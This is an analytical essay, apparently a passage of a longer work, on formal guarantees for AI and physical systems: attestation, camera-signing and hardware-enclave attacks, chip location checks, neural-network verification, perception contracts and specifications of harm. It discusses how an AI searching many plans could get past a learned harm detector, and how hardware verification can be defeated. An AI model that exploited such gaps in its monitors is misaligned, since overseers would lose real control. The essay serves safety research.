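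Satellite navigation can create less obvious common causes of failure. According to IATA's risk assessment, interference can disrupt an aircraft's navigation, its terrain warning system and the position reports that other aircraft and air traffic control receive. The terrain warning system is meant to catch navigation errors, but it uses the same satellite position, so one false signal can put the aircraft in the wrong place on the map and also trigger a false "pull up" warning or suppress a real one. A receiver that uses several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, adds redundancy, but IATA questions how well it would withstand interference across the whole range of frequencies.

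A source that works by a different physical principle gives better protection. Radio beacons on the ground do not depend on satellites, and neither do inertial systems, which track an aircraft's movements from its own accelerations. Inertial systems drift, so some aircraft correct them with satellite positions. This also lets a false signal into the system that was supposed to provide the check. EASA lists errors in these combined positions among the symptoms of spoofing.

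### Choosing the number of faults

In Jackson's terms, redundancy changes what W has to contain. With one rain gauge, the insurer has to assume that the gauge is right, but if it takes the median of 21 gauges, it only has to assume that at most ten are wrong. This assumption is much weaker and so much safer, but it is still about the world, and the insurer needs evidence for it, such as how far apart the gauges are, who can get to them and whether they share parts or a maintenance crew. The two farmers in Colorado tampered with several gauges within a year.

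A proof that uses redundancy therefore bounds the error on the condition that at most *f* sensors are wrong. Engineers can calculate the bound for several values of *f* to see where the right action changes. For the storage tank, the cooling system can stay off if at most two thermometers are faulty, because the temperature is then no higher than 13 degrees. If three may be faulty, the tank could be at 22 degrees. The decision depends on whether A, B and C could all be wrong together, which a technician might discover by inspecting the tank and noticing the cold-water pipe.

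## Signatures, secure hardware and the identity of the machine

Marzullo's method depends on the four temperature readings having come from the four thermometers. If the readings arrive over a network, someone could have forged them, so the cooling system's computer needs evidence of where each one came from. Users of a proof need similar evidence about the computer itself, because a proof about one controller offers no protection if a different one is running the tank. Signatures and secure hardware can supply part of this evidence.

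### From a signed reading to an attestation

A valid signature shows that a rainfall report was signed with a particular key and has not been altered since. To link that key to a weather station, the insurer needs a certificate signed by the manufacturer, stating that it put the key into that station.

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. In a typical design, it works like this:

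1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the station's chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the station starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and even a one-letter change to the file produces a different hash.
3. The insurer sends the station a random number.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number.
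5. The insurer checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording.

Each step towards the rain needs a further assumption:

| What the insurer wants to know | Evidence | What the insurer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the report | The signature | The cryptography is sound |
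| This station sent it | The signature and certificate | The certificate is accurate and the key never left the station |
| The station runs the approved software | The signed hash | The chip measures honestly and nobody changed the software after it loaded |
| The figure came from the gauge | None | Nobody interfered with the wire between gauge and chip |
| That much rain fell | None | The gauge is accurate and nothing covers or fills it |

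A signed approval from a person has a similar gap, between the key and the person who is supposed to hold it.

The hash is the strongest link between a proof and a running system. If the insurer has a proof about a program and the hashes match, the station loaded that program. But nobody can hash a circuit board, and the certificate identifies the chip without describing its circuits. The insurer therefore relies on the manufacturer's statement that the key is inside a genuine chip. This makes the manufacturer an oracle too, since it reports an outside fact that the insurer cannot verify by cryptography.

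### Cameras that sign their pictures

News organisations and camera makers use signatures to record where photographs come from. Their standard is named C2PA after the group that created it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the signed records are called content credentials. The camera signs a record containing a hash of the picture and some details about it, which Nikon's manual lists as the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Editing software can add signed entries, so a newspaper can trace a picture back to the camera.

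Nikon released this function for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that early in September a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could bypass the authenticity check. The bypass could make the camera put a valid signature on a picture from another source. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

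Horshack had not stolen a key or broken any cryptography. The signature correctly showed that the camera had signed the picture, but people took it to mean that the camera had photographed the scene. Formal verification could help with a fault like this, because a specification could require every pixel in a signed picture to come from the camera's own sensor during that exposure. An attempt to prove that the camera met this requirement would have failed on the multiple-exposure mode.

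That specification would still allow a photograph of a screen. A forger can generate a false picture, display it on a monitor and photograph it with a camera that is working correctly. Every pixel comes from the sensor, the time is right, and the credentials are genuine. Sony has added depth information to some of its cameras' signed records, which can reveal that the subject was a flat screen. The forger then has to fake the depth as well as the image, but could still do this by staging the scene with actors and real objects.

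Revoking a certificate works only if people who check pictures find out about it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that validation tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so a picture with a revoked certificate could still pass. heise online's *Photo news* also notes that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images. A certificate's current status is one more outside fact, and a tool that doesn't check it is relying on old information. Revocation also hurts honest photographers, because their genuine pictures lose their proof of origin too.

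Camera makers have continued with the standard. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history. A trusted timestamp is an outside service's record that a signature existed at a given time. If a thief steals a camera's key in June, a newspaper can still accept pictures with timestamps from May. Timestamps would have done little for Nikon's customers, because the fault was in the firmware that introduced Nikon's service.

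### Trusted execution environments

The owner of a weather station might change its software after the chip has computed the hash, or copy the key from the chip's memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that guards against both. It isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and usually encrypts the data it keeps in main memory. Even the computer's owner should be unable to look inside. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) as existing secure hardware.

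Town Crier, an oracle that Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, used SGX to prove that a figure came from a particular website, which an ordinary reporter cannot do. A program inside the protected area opens the connection to the website, reads the figure and signs it. An attestation ties the signing key to the program's published code, so users do not have to trust the server's operator, who can delay or withhold the figure but should be unable to change it. If the website publishes a wrong figure, Town Crier will deliver that wrong figure.

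In October 2025 academic researchers published two studies, WireTap and TEE.fail, of attacks by someone with physical access to a server. They found that such an attacker could defeat protected areas on current Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 worth of equipment. On Intel machines they extracted the keys used for attestation, which an attacker can use to vouch for a program that is not running in a protected area. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines attestations for Nvidia's AI chips, which depend on the server's processor. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

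That is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking a customer, so the protected area mainly has to keep out hackers and other tenants. It is much less reasonable for an oracle whose anonymous operator could profit from a false report, or for a treaty that limits what a government may do with its own AI chips. In both cases, whoever has a motive to cheat also has physical access to the server. Attestation from these processors can still support a guarantee there, but only if we also assume that somebody else controls access to the machine.

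### Is this the machine in the proof?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, has asked how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes. Its transistors and wires would have to match the proof's description, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors. He sees no straightforward way to establish this. It is even harder for an AI service on the internet, because its users never see the machine.

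Ammann, the director of ARIA's programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication, to show that it belongs to a specified system and that nobody has changed it since. Hardware such as flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) could make this possible. FlexHEG is a proposal to enclose an AI chip and a secure processor in tamper-resistant packaging, so that the processor can check whether the chip's work complies with agreed rules. Ammann accepts that users would also have to trust that nobody has tampered with this hardware.

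Her reply answers the part of Dickson's question that concerns software. A signed hash can connect a proof to a particular program or set of AI model weights, and would reveal a change to either. For the hardware, users have to assume that a small secure processor is genuine and intact, instead of assuming that every wire in the computer matches the proof. This is an improvement because experts can examine a small component far more thoroughly than a data centre.

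Ammann claims that one benefit of guaranteed safe AI is that parties who don't trust each other could check its guarantees independently. For example, they might confirm that a computing cluster had not exceeded an agreed amount of training. But these parties are also the least likely to assume that each other's chips are secure. If one country designs the secure processor, the other may reasonably fear a backdoor.

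With some cryptographic methods, the operator of a computer can produce a short mathematical proof that a given program, run on a given input, yields a given output. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the computer, and a zero-knowledge version keeps chosen data secret. As long as the cryptography holds, a faulty or malicious chip could not produce a valid proof of a wrong result. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the program, which is a problem for large AI models. The proofs do not establish that the input was true or that the motor received the output, and they cannot rule out that the same computer was also doing something else.

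Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA still lists the problem as open. People who did not carry out a verification need good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in question, "and not some other system". According to the plan, zero-knowledge proofs, supply-chain security and confidential computing (which relies on trusted execution environments) are relevant, but adapting them requires further work. The attacks of October 2025 support that assessment, particularly for confidential computing.

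### Detecting tampering

Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware would have to stay trustworthy even when an enemy has possession of it. Its main defence is to detect tampering and respond by erasing its keys, a step engineers call zeroisation. A device might carry sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, with precise rules for when to warn other devices or delete its secrets. They want proofs that such a device would detect every physically possible attack.

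If a station erases its signing key when somebody opens it, the insurer receives no valid report and can send an inspector. If the station kept the key, it could go on signing false reports, and the insurer could not distinguish them from those of an intact station. In the four-variable model, erasing the key means that a valid signature rules out the states in which the device detected an attack. Makers of the security modules that banks use to store keys have relied on this principle for decades.

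Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable equipment. This is acceptable for a DNA synthesizer, which is safe when it makes nothing. But a ventilator or a flying drone can cause harm by stopping, so its designers have to choose between a device that an attacker can switch off and one that keeps running after possible tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a physical version of zeroisation, in which a laboratory destroys its dangerous chemicals or biological materials when it detects an intruder.

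Tamper sensors detect only changes made after a device leaves the factory, so they would miss a "demonically clever" attack that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, in which somebody adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They propose protecting the manufacturing process, tracking each chip afterwards, and designing chips that are easier to inspect. This requires evidence about a factory, which may be in another country.

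Some attacks do not require anyone to touch the device. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, which affects most memory chips. A program that reads memory cells in a certain pattern can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. A proof about the processor's digital logic would not cover this, because in that logic reading one cell never alters another. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the memory's electromagnetic and material physics. He adds that an attacker may be able to break an engineering model at a deeper level, for instance by changing how a steel beam is made so that it is weaker than the model assumes.

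Sensors are harder to protect than chips because they must be exposed to what they measure. A manufacturer can seal a chip in resin and surround it with alarms, but a rain gauge needs a hole at the top and a camera needs a lens. The farmers in Colorado who poured silicone into rain gauges used the opening meant for rain. Tamper detection can protect everything behind such an opening, but an attacker can still manipulate what is in front of it.

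### The unpickable lock

Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested a small project to test whether proofs can cover a physical device. The goal would be to design a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Engineers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, verify human designs, and have AI create new ones. A lock is a good test because it has few parts, ordinary mechanics describes it well, and many experts enjoy trying to pick locks.

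Omohundro proposes a lock in which one part reads the key's shape and a separate part checks whether that shape is correct. In ordinary locks, the same pins do both, so a picker can feel how close each pin is to the right position. If the two parts were separate, nothing within the picker's reach would depend on the correct key.

Commenters on the proposal asked what counts as picking a lock. One asked about a key-shaped tool with pressure sensors and cuts that adjust electronically. Omohundro replied that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. A proof might therefore cover every rigid tool that fits into the keyhole but not X-rays, acid or a drill. The buyer of the lock would have to judge whether burglars will use only the methods the proof covers.

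Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the project would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design, with a proof that mechanical picking cannot open it, and at least three locks built to that design. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick one of the locks by the end of 2027 and failed.

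Goldhaber has since put his chances of winning below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. With less than a month left, no such lock seems to have appeared. A win for Hatfield-Dodds would be weak evidence that the lock is impossible, since he also wins if nobody tries, but better evidence of what researchers prioritise. Since the bet began, they have used AI to verify large amounts of software, while a hobbyist's three-part challenge with a mechanical proof attracted no team.

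People keep building supposedly unpickable locks without proving that they can't be picked. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covers the defeat of one in May 2026. A reader of the article argued that operating any lock must cause some measurable difference inside it, so a lock can only be called "unpickable" given a limit on the picker's effort. Omohundro's class of attackers is a formal version of that limit.

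### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A guarantee about a chip's physical location needs surprisingly few assumptions. Suppose a US chipmaker sells AI chips to a data centre in Singapore and wants to know that nobody has moved them to China. GPS coordinates reported by a chip can be spoofed, so a trusted server in Singapore can instead send the chip a fresh random number and time how long the signed reply takes.

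No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, and this one has to go to the chip and back. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

```
d ≤ c × t / 2
  = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2
  = 1,500 km      for a reply within 10 milliseconds
```

Hainan, China's southern island province, is more than 1,800 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, so a chip that replies to a query from Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

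Cryptographers call this distance bounding and have studied it since the 1990s. It works against a dishonest owner because the owner can make the chip seem farther away but not closer. Delaying the reply loosens the bound on the chip's distance without making it false. The owner can't make the signal travel faster than light, and can't reply early without guessing the random number, which is hopeless if the number is long enough.

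Delays make it harder for a chip to pass a location test based on how quickly it replies to a server. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres per second, cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself add time. Even with a straight cable and no other delays, a chip would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server to reply in 10 milliseconds. A late reply doesn't show that the chip is in China, because it may have come from a busy network in Singapore. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of every server that gets a fast reply.

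The calculation locates whatever holds the key, so the most important assumption is that the key never left the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer on time while the chip works in Shenzhen. The part that signs must also be inseparable from the part that does the AI computing, or the smuggler could leave the signing part behind and ship the other. The server's own clock and location must be right as well, but the chipmaker controls those. Verifying the chip's location therefore depends mainly on whether its hardware can prevent its owner from extracting the key, and WireTap and TEE.fail showed that some current server processors cannot.

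The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad, and the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring them that July. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software to estimate where its chips are, based partly on the delay in their communication with its servers. Nvidia planned to let customers choose whether to install it. An honest data centre could use the software to keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. For enforcement, a rule would have to make the check compulsory and treat a chip that stops responding as missing until an inspector finds it.

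## Specifications that name things no sensor reports

A simple formula converts a chip's reply time into a limit on how far away it can be, but no such formula determines whether a camera's output shows a pedestrian. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes an experimental system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway using colour pictures of 240 by 320 pixels. Each picture consists of 230,400 numbers, none of which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Likewise, a DNA synthesizer receives a string of the letters A, C, G and T, but the rule it should obey is about pathogens. In each case the rule concerns something the equipment doesn't report, even if the equipment works perfectly and nobody has tampered with it.

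Engineers usually fill this gap with a neural network that learns from labelled examples, because nobody can write down a rule for which arrays of numbers show a pedestrian. The network is part of the program, so in principle a proof could cover it, but the proof would need that rule as its specification.

### What a robustness proof covers

Researchers who verify neural networks therefore usually prove a different property, local robustness. A network N is locally robust at a picture x, for a small number ε, if

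```
N(x′) = N(x)   for every picture x′ in which no value
               differs from its value in x by more than ε
```

If ε is 2/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by up to two steps. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels then has up to 5³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, so verification tools calculate with ranges. If an artificial neuron subtracts an input between 0.1 and 0.2 from one between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The tools carry such bounds through every layer. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

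Local robustness is useful against an attacker who changes a picture too slightly for people to notice. But it only requires the network's answers to similar pictures to match each other, not to be correct. A network that labels every picture "empty road" is robust everywhere, for any ε. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for empty road, a robustness proof at that picture guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network's answer is provably robust and matches the answer given by whoever labelled the picture.

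The proof also covers only a tiny neighbourhood of each test picture, and a new photograph of a street will almost never fall inside any of these neighbourhoods. The MetaRoom benchmark tests the more realistic case of a moving camera, but the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### How far verification has come

Researchers compare their tools in a competition every year. The table shows some of the results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). "Refuted" means the tool found an input that violates the property.

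| Task | Parameters in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 properties proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 proved out of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | None proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |
| Pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 proved and 33 refuted, out of 200 |
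| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | All 18 proved |

Architecture can be an obstacle as well as size. The tool handled the largest network in the table, although some of the properties tested on that network let only a single pixel change. It had more trouble with transformers, the design behind today's language models, even in versions with two or three layers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test may not reveal when a tool wrongly reports a proof. ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

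These tools also don't yet have to produce proofs that a small, separate program like Lean's kernel can check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, users have to trust the tool. Many of the tools also reason about exact numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones.

Training a network to be provably robust can make it less accurate. One of the competition's networks labels 83.5 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66 per cent for changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labels only 57.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy is 35.5 per cent.

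The same difficulty arises with text. Another benchmark concerns sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the benchmark's designers draw a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The tool must then prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

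Omohundro agrees that this kind of verification is unlikely to be practical for large transformers. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he explains that he and his co-authors instead want a gatekeeper to check such a model's proposed actions. This avoids verifying the model, but the gatekeeper of a self-driving car would still have to determine where the pedestrians are.

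### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how far a network's estimates may be from the truth, and engineers then prove that the controller is safe for every error within that limit. Neither the contract nor the proof has to define what a pedestrian or a lane looks like in pixels. Suppose a car must brake whenever the vehicle ahead is within 25 metres, and the contract limits the error in the network's distance estimate to 5 metres. A controller that brakes at any estimate of 30 metres or less will then always brake in time.

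More generally, let *x* be the true state, *e* the environment, such as the weather, and *h*(*x*, *e*) the network's estimate. M(*x*) is the set of estimates that the contract allows in state *x*, and R is a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The contract has two conditions:

```
Conformance: for every x in R and every e covered by the contract,
             h(x, e) is in M(x)
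Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate in M(x),
             the controller's next action keeps the system in R
```

Mathematics can establish correctness. Conformance is a world assumption, which engineers can only test against data.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the simulator gave the controllers the exact positions, the car was safe in all 54. When two neural networks estimated the positions from camera pictures, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog, and in no others.

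Miao and colleagues then added a module that works backwards from each estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it, which is the set K(*i*) from the four-variable model. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the contract holds. In the simulation, the module made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened those journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. In the other 12, the contract did not hold because the true state was sometimes outside the set. Miao and colleagues had used a neural network to learn the sets from about 5,000 examples, and on new data the sets contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

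This measurement was possible because the simulator records where every car is. On a real road, engineers would have to check the estimates against a more accurate instrument, in all the weather the contract covers.

Other researchers replace the fixed limit with probabilities. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the network with a probabilistic model and treats the aircraft's movement as a chain of random steps. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines this with separate models for bright and dark conditions, because a single model treats the light as changing randomly from moment to moment.

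That can make a serious failure look much too rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a network misreads 1 per cent of bright pictures and 40 per cent of dark ones, that half of all journeys take place in the dark, and that five misreadings in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway. Then the chance that any given five pictures are all misread is approximately:

```
Light changes at random:   (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40)⁵ = 0.0004
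Light stays the same:      0.5 × 0.01⁵ + 0.5 × 0.40⁵  = 0.005
```

The second figure is about 14 times the first, although the network misreads equally many pictures overall.

Errors can also depend on location. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that a taxiing network mistook a runway marking for the centreline, and that its errors were particularly dangerous near the runway's edges. A contract can exclude such conditions if engineers know about them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents a method for finding the conditions in which an aircraft can land safely by camera, and the method identified a low sun as a possible danger. Excluding a low sun still requires an assumption about the world, but a pilot can check it.

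### A generated picture instead of a camera

Researchers can also include a model of the camera in the proof. They train a generative network to produce the image the camera would see from a given position, then feed that image to the steering network. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, a tool can check whole ranges of positions instead of tiny changes to individual pictures. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving in 59 cases that the steering command stays close to the result of a simpler formula and disproving this in the other.

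The proof covers every picture the generator can draw from those inputs, but real pictures may not be among them. The drone model with gusts from every direction was safe to rely on because it allowed more than real wind can do. A generator trained on sample pictures may leave out things a real camera can see. If it never draws the marking that misled the taxiing network, the proof does not cover that marking. Such a generator belongs at Level 1 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of world models, the level for trained simulators whose workings nobody can inspect.

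### Networks inside the rule

With a contract or a generated picture, engineers can still write the safety rule themselves, for example as a maximum distance from the centreline. They can also put a neural network into the rule:

```
Whenever Pedestrian(picture) is true, the car brakes.
```

`Pedestrian` is a learned predicate, a network that outputs yes or no. A proof can show that the car obeys this rule for every possible image. If the network fails to recognise a man in a dark coat, the car may hit him without violating the specification.

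Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by potential safety, as they do world models:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The judgement of a pool of people |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Logical rules that use neural networks to represent some human concepts |
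| 5 | Formal rules that AI puts together from parts that people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

Local robustness is at Level 3. A lane-keeping rule is also at Level 3, whether engineers prove it with a perception contract or a generative model, because both methods put the uncertain part in the world model. A rule that uses learned predicates is at Level 4 because the uncertain part is in the specification. Being at Level 4 does not make a rule safer in practice. Engineers can measure how often a distance estimate is wrong, but "pedestrian" has borderline cases, and "harm" has many more.

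A learned predicate is a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may work well in normal situations and fail once an AI optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody aims at it. Suppose a network that detects harmful plans misses one in 10,000. It will almost certainly catch a person who proposes a single harmful plan, but an AI that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. Each of those plans satisfies the predicate, so a proof that it does will be valid even though the plan is harmful.

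Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so it has no reason to keep optimising. This would help when safe plans are easy to find. When they are rare or expensive, the search may still find a plan that the network wrongly accepts before it finds a safe one.

### Which DNA is harmful?

A DNA synthesis machine is given the exact sequence, so no camera is needed to identify it. The difficulty is entirely in defining which sequences to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues' specification would reject sequences usable for producing pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept sequences that benefit health.

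Andrew Dickson, the critic who asked how anyone can match a proof to a machine, argues that nobody can prove a sequence harmless in this way. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and he notes that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

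Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety does not require a precise prediction. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person. She would therefore model each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and check whether any could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would be harmless to people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

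Ammann is right about the form of the argument. If every infection requires entry, a test that reliably rules out entry also rules out infection, and nobody has to predict symptoms. Her test is a sound over-approximation in the same sense as the drone's wind model, provided that the model of entry is complete, which is a demanding condition. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that contained only proteins would be incomplete.

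But the test covers only part of the specification:

```
Harmful(s) = Infects(s) or Toxic(s) or HarmsInAnotherWay(s)
```

A sequence can cause harm even when `Infects` has been ruled out. Some toxins act on the outside of a cell, and some bacteria cause disease without entering cells. A sequence may also encode an enzyme that is harmless itself but helps make a toxic chemical. Each of these cases would need its own test, and biologists would have to show that the list of tests was complete. The `Infects` test also refuses useful therapies, so it fails the half of the specification that requires the machine to accept beneficial sequences.

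Ammann has a plan that would let the machine refuse fewer proteins. Researchers would develop antibodies against the proteins that the test flags, and the machine would refuse only those that no antibody can neutralise. She acknowledges that this is too hard for now. It would also change the guarantee, because people would be safe only if the right antibody reached them in time.

Omohundro's proposal is simpler. He writes in his comment that he and his co-authors had in mind a machine that makes only the sequences on a "whitelist", which a biosafety board might draw up. They never meant the machine to judge which sequences are safe. A proof could cover the whole comparison with the list, as it could for a list of forbidden sequences. A whitelist is safer because the machine would not make anything the board has not considered. But researchers often order DNA because it is new, and each new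 sequence would have to wait for the board. The board would also face Dickson's question of how anyone can tell that a sequence is harmless.

Today's screening software works more like a list of forbidden sequences, since it largely looks for similarity to known threats. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software missed many of the new versions. After developers updated the software, it caught most of them, but not all. The study shows that similarity is a proxy for danger and that AI can make it a less reliable one. It does not establish how many of the redesigned proteins would have been dangerous, because the researchers did not make them.

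### Must a specification of harm be incomplete?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Let O be the true answer in a randomly chosen case, such as whether a DNA order is harmful, and let S be the answer that the specification gives. (Young writes I for the specification.) The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the true answer is at the start. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification's answer removes. Young's claim is that for any ambiguous or context-dependent concept outside the system,

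```
I(O; S) < H(O)
```

so some uncertainty always remains.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. But that theorem allows the two sides to be equal. Suppose O is whether less than 50 millimetres of rain fell, and the gauge is accurate. The answer is uncertain beforehand, so H(O) is above zero, but the reading settles it. To rule out equality, Young has to assume that the available data never settle the answer. This assumption is plausible for harm, which can depend on a customer's intentions or on a question about which reasonable people disagree, but it does not follow from information theory.

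If we grant the assumption, every specification of harm will give the wrong answer in some cases. It does not follow that every specification is unsafe, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of how well an AI is aligned. Suppose a company receives 1,000 DNA orders, of which 100 are harmful, and can choose between two tests:

| Test | Harmful orders approved | Harmless orders refused | Young's ratio |
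|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 200 | 0.41 |
| Lenient | 5 | 0 | 0.90 |

The lenient test has a much higher ratio because its answers are more informative overall, but it approves five dangerous orders. The cautious test defines harm poorly but is a good safety rule, because a safety rule can leave borderline cases unresolved as long as it refuses them. Someone still has to show that the rule refuses every harmful order, and Ammann's cell-entry test does not show this.

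How much a specification leaves out also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information about what people truly value an objective must contain for an AI pursuing it to achieve a given level of that value. One version of the proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. In practice, similar outcomes often have similar values, so a short specification may achieve more than this bound suggests. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to closing a specification to later revision, but it expressly does not claim that specification is useless.

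Young also argues that checking an AI's interpretation of its instructions is intractable, because even a simplified version is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but many individual cases are manageable. One benchmark in the 2026 competition turned 100 random instances of 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all.

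Young's remedy is to limit what a machine can physically do, just as a circuit breaker cuts off a current regardless of the software's commands. A hardware limit on a robot arm's force needs no definition of harm, and engineers can measure whether the arm stays within it. The limit can prevent the arm from crushing a patient's hand, but not from giving the patient the wrong medicine.

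## Human instructions, approvals and judgements as inputs

A limit on a robot arm's force does not settle which medicine the arm should hand to a patient. That information comes from a doctor's prescription, so the doctor is an input to the system, as the rain gauge is to the crop insurance. If the doctor signs electronically, a computer can check some facts about the prescription but not others:

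| What a computer can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|
| Which key signed | Whether the doctor was the one using the key |
| When, if there is a trusted timestamp | Whether the doctor had read the patient's notes by then |
| Which rule allowed it, such as "licensed doctors may prescribe this" | Whether somebody had deceived or threatened the doctor |
| That nobody changed the text afterwards | Whether the doctor meant 10 milligrams or 100 |

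A proof can cover the left column, given the usual assumptions about cryptography and clocks. The right column depends on the doctor's circumstances and state of mind, which no device measures. A hospital can reduce the risk by having a pharmacist review each prescription, but the pharmacist's signature has the same limits.

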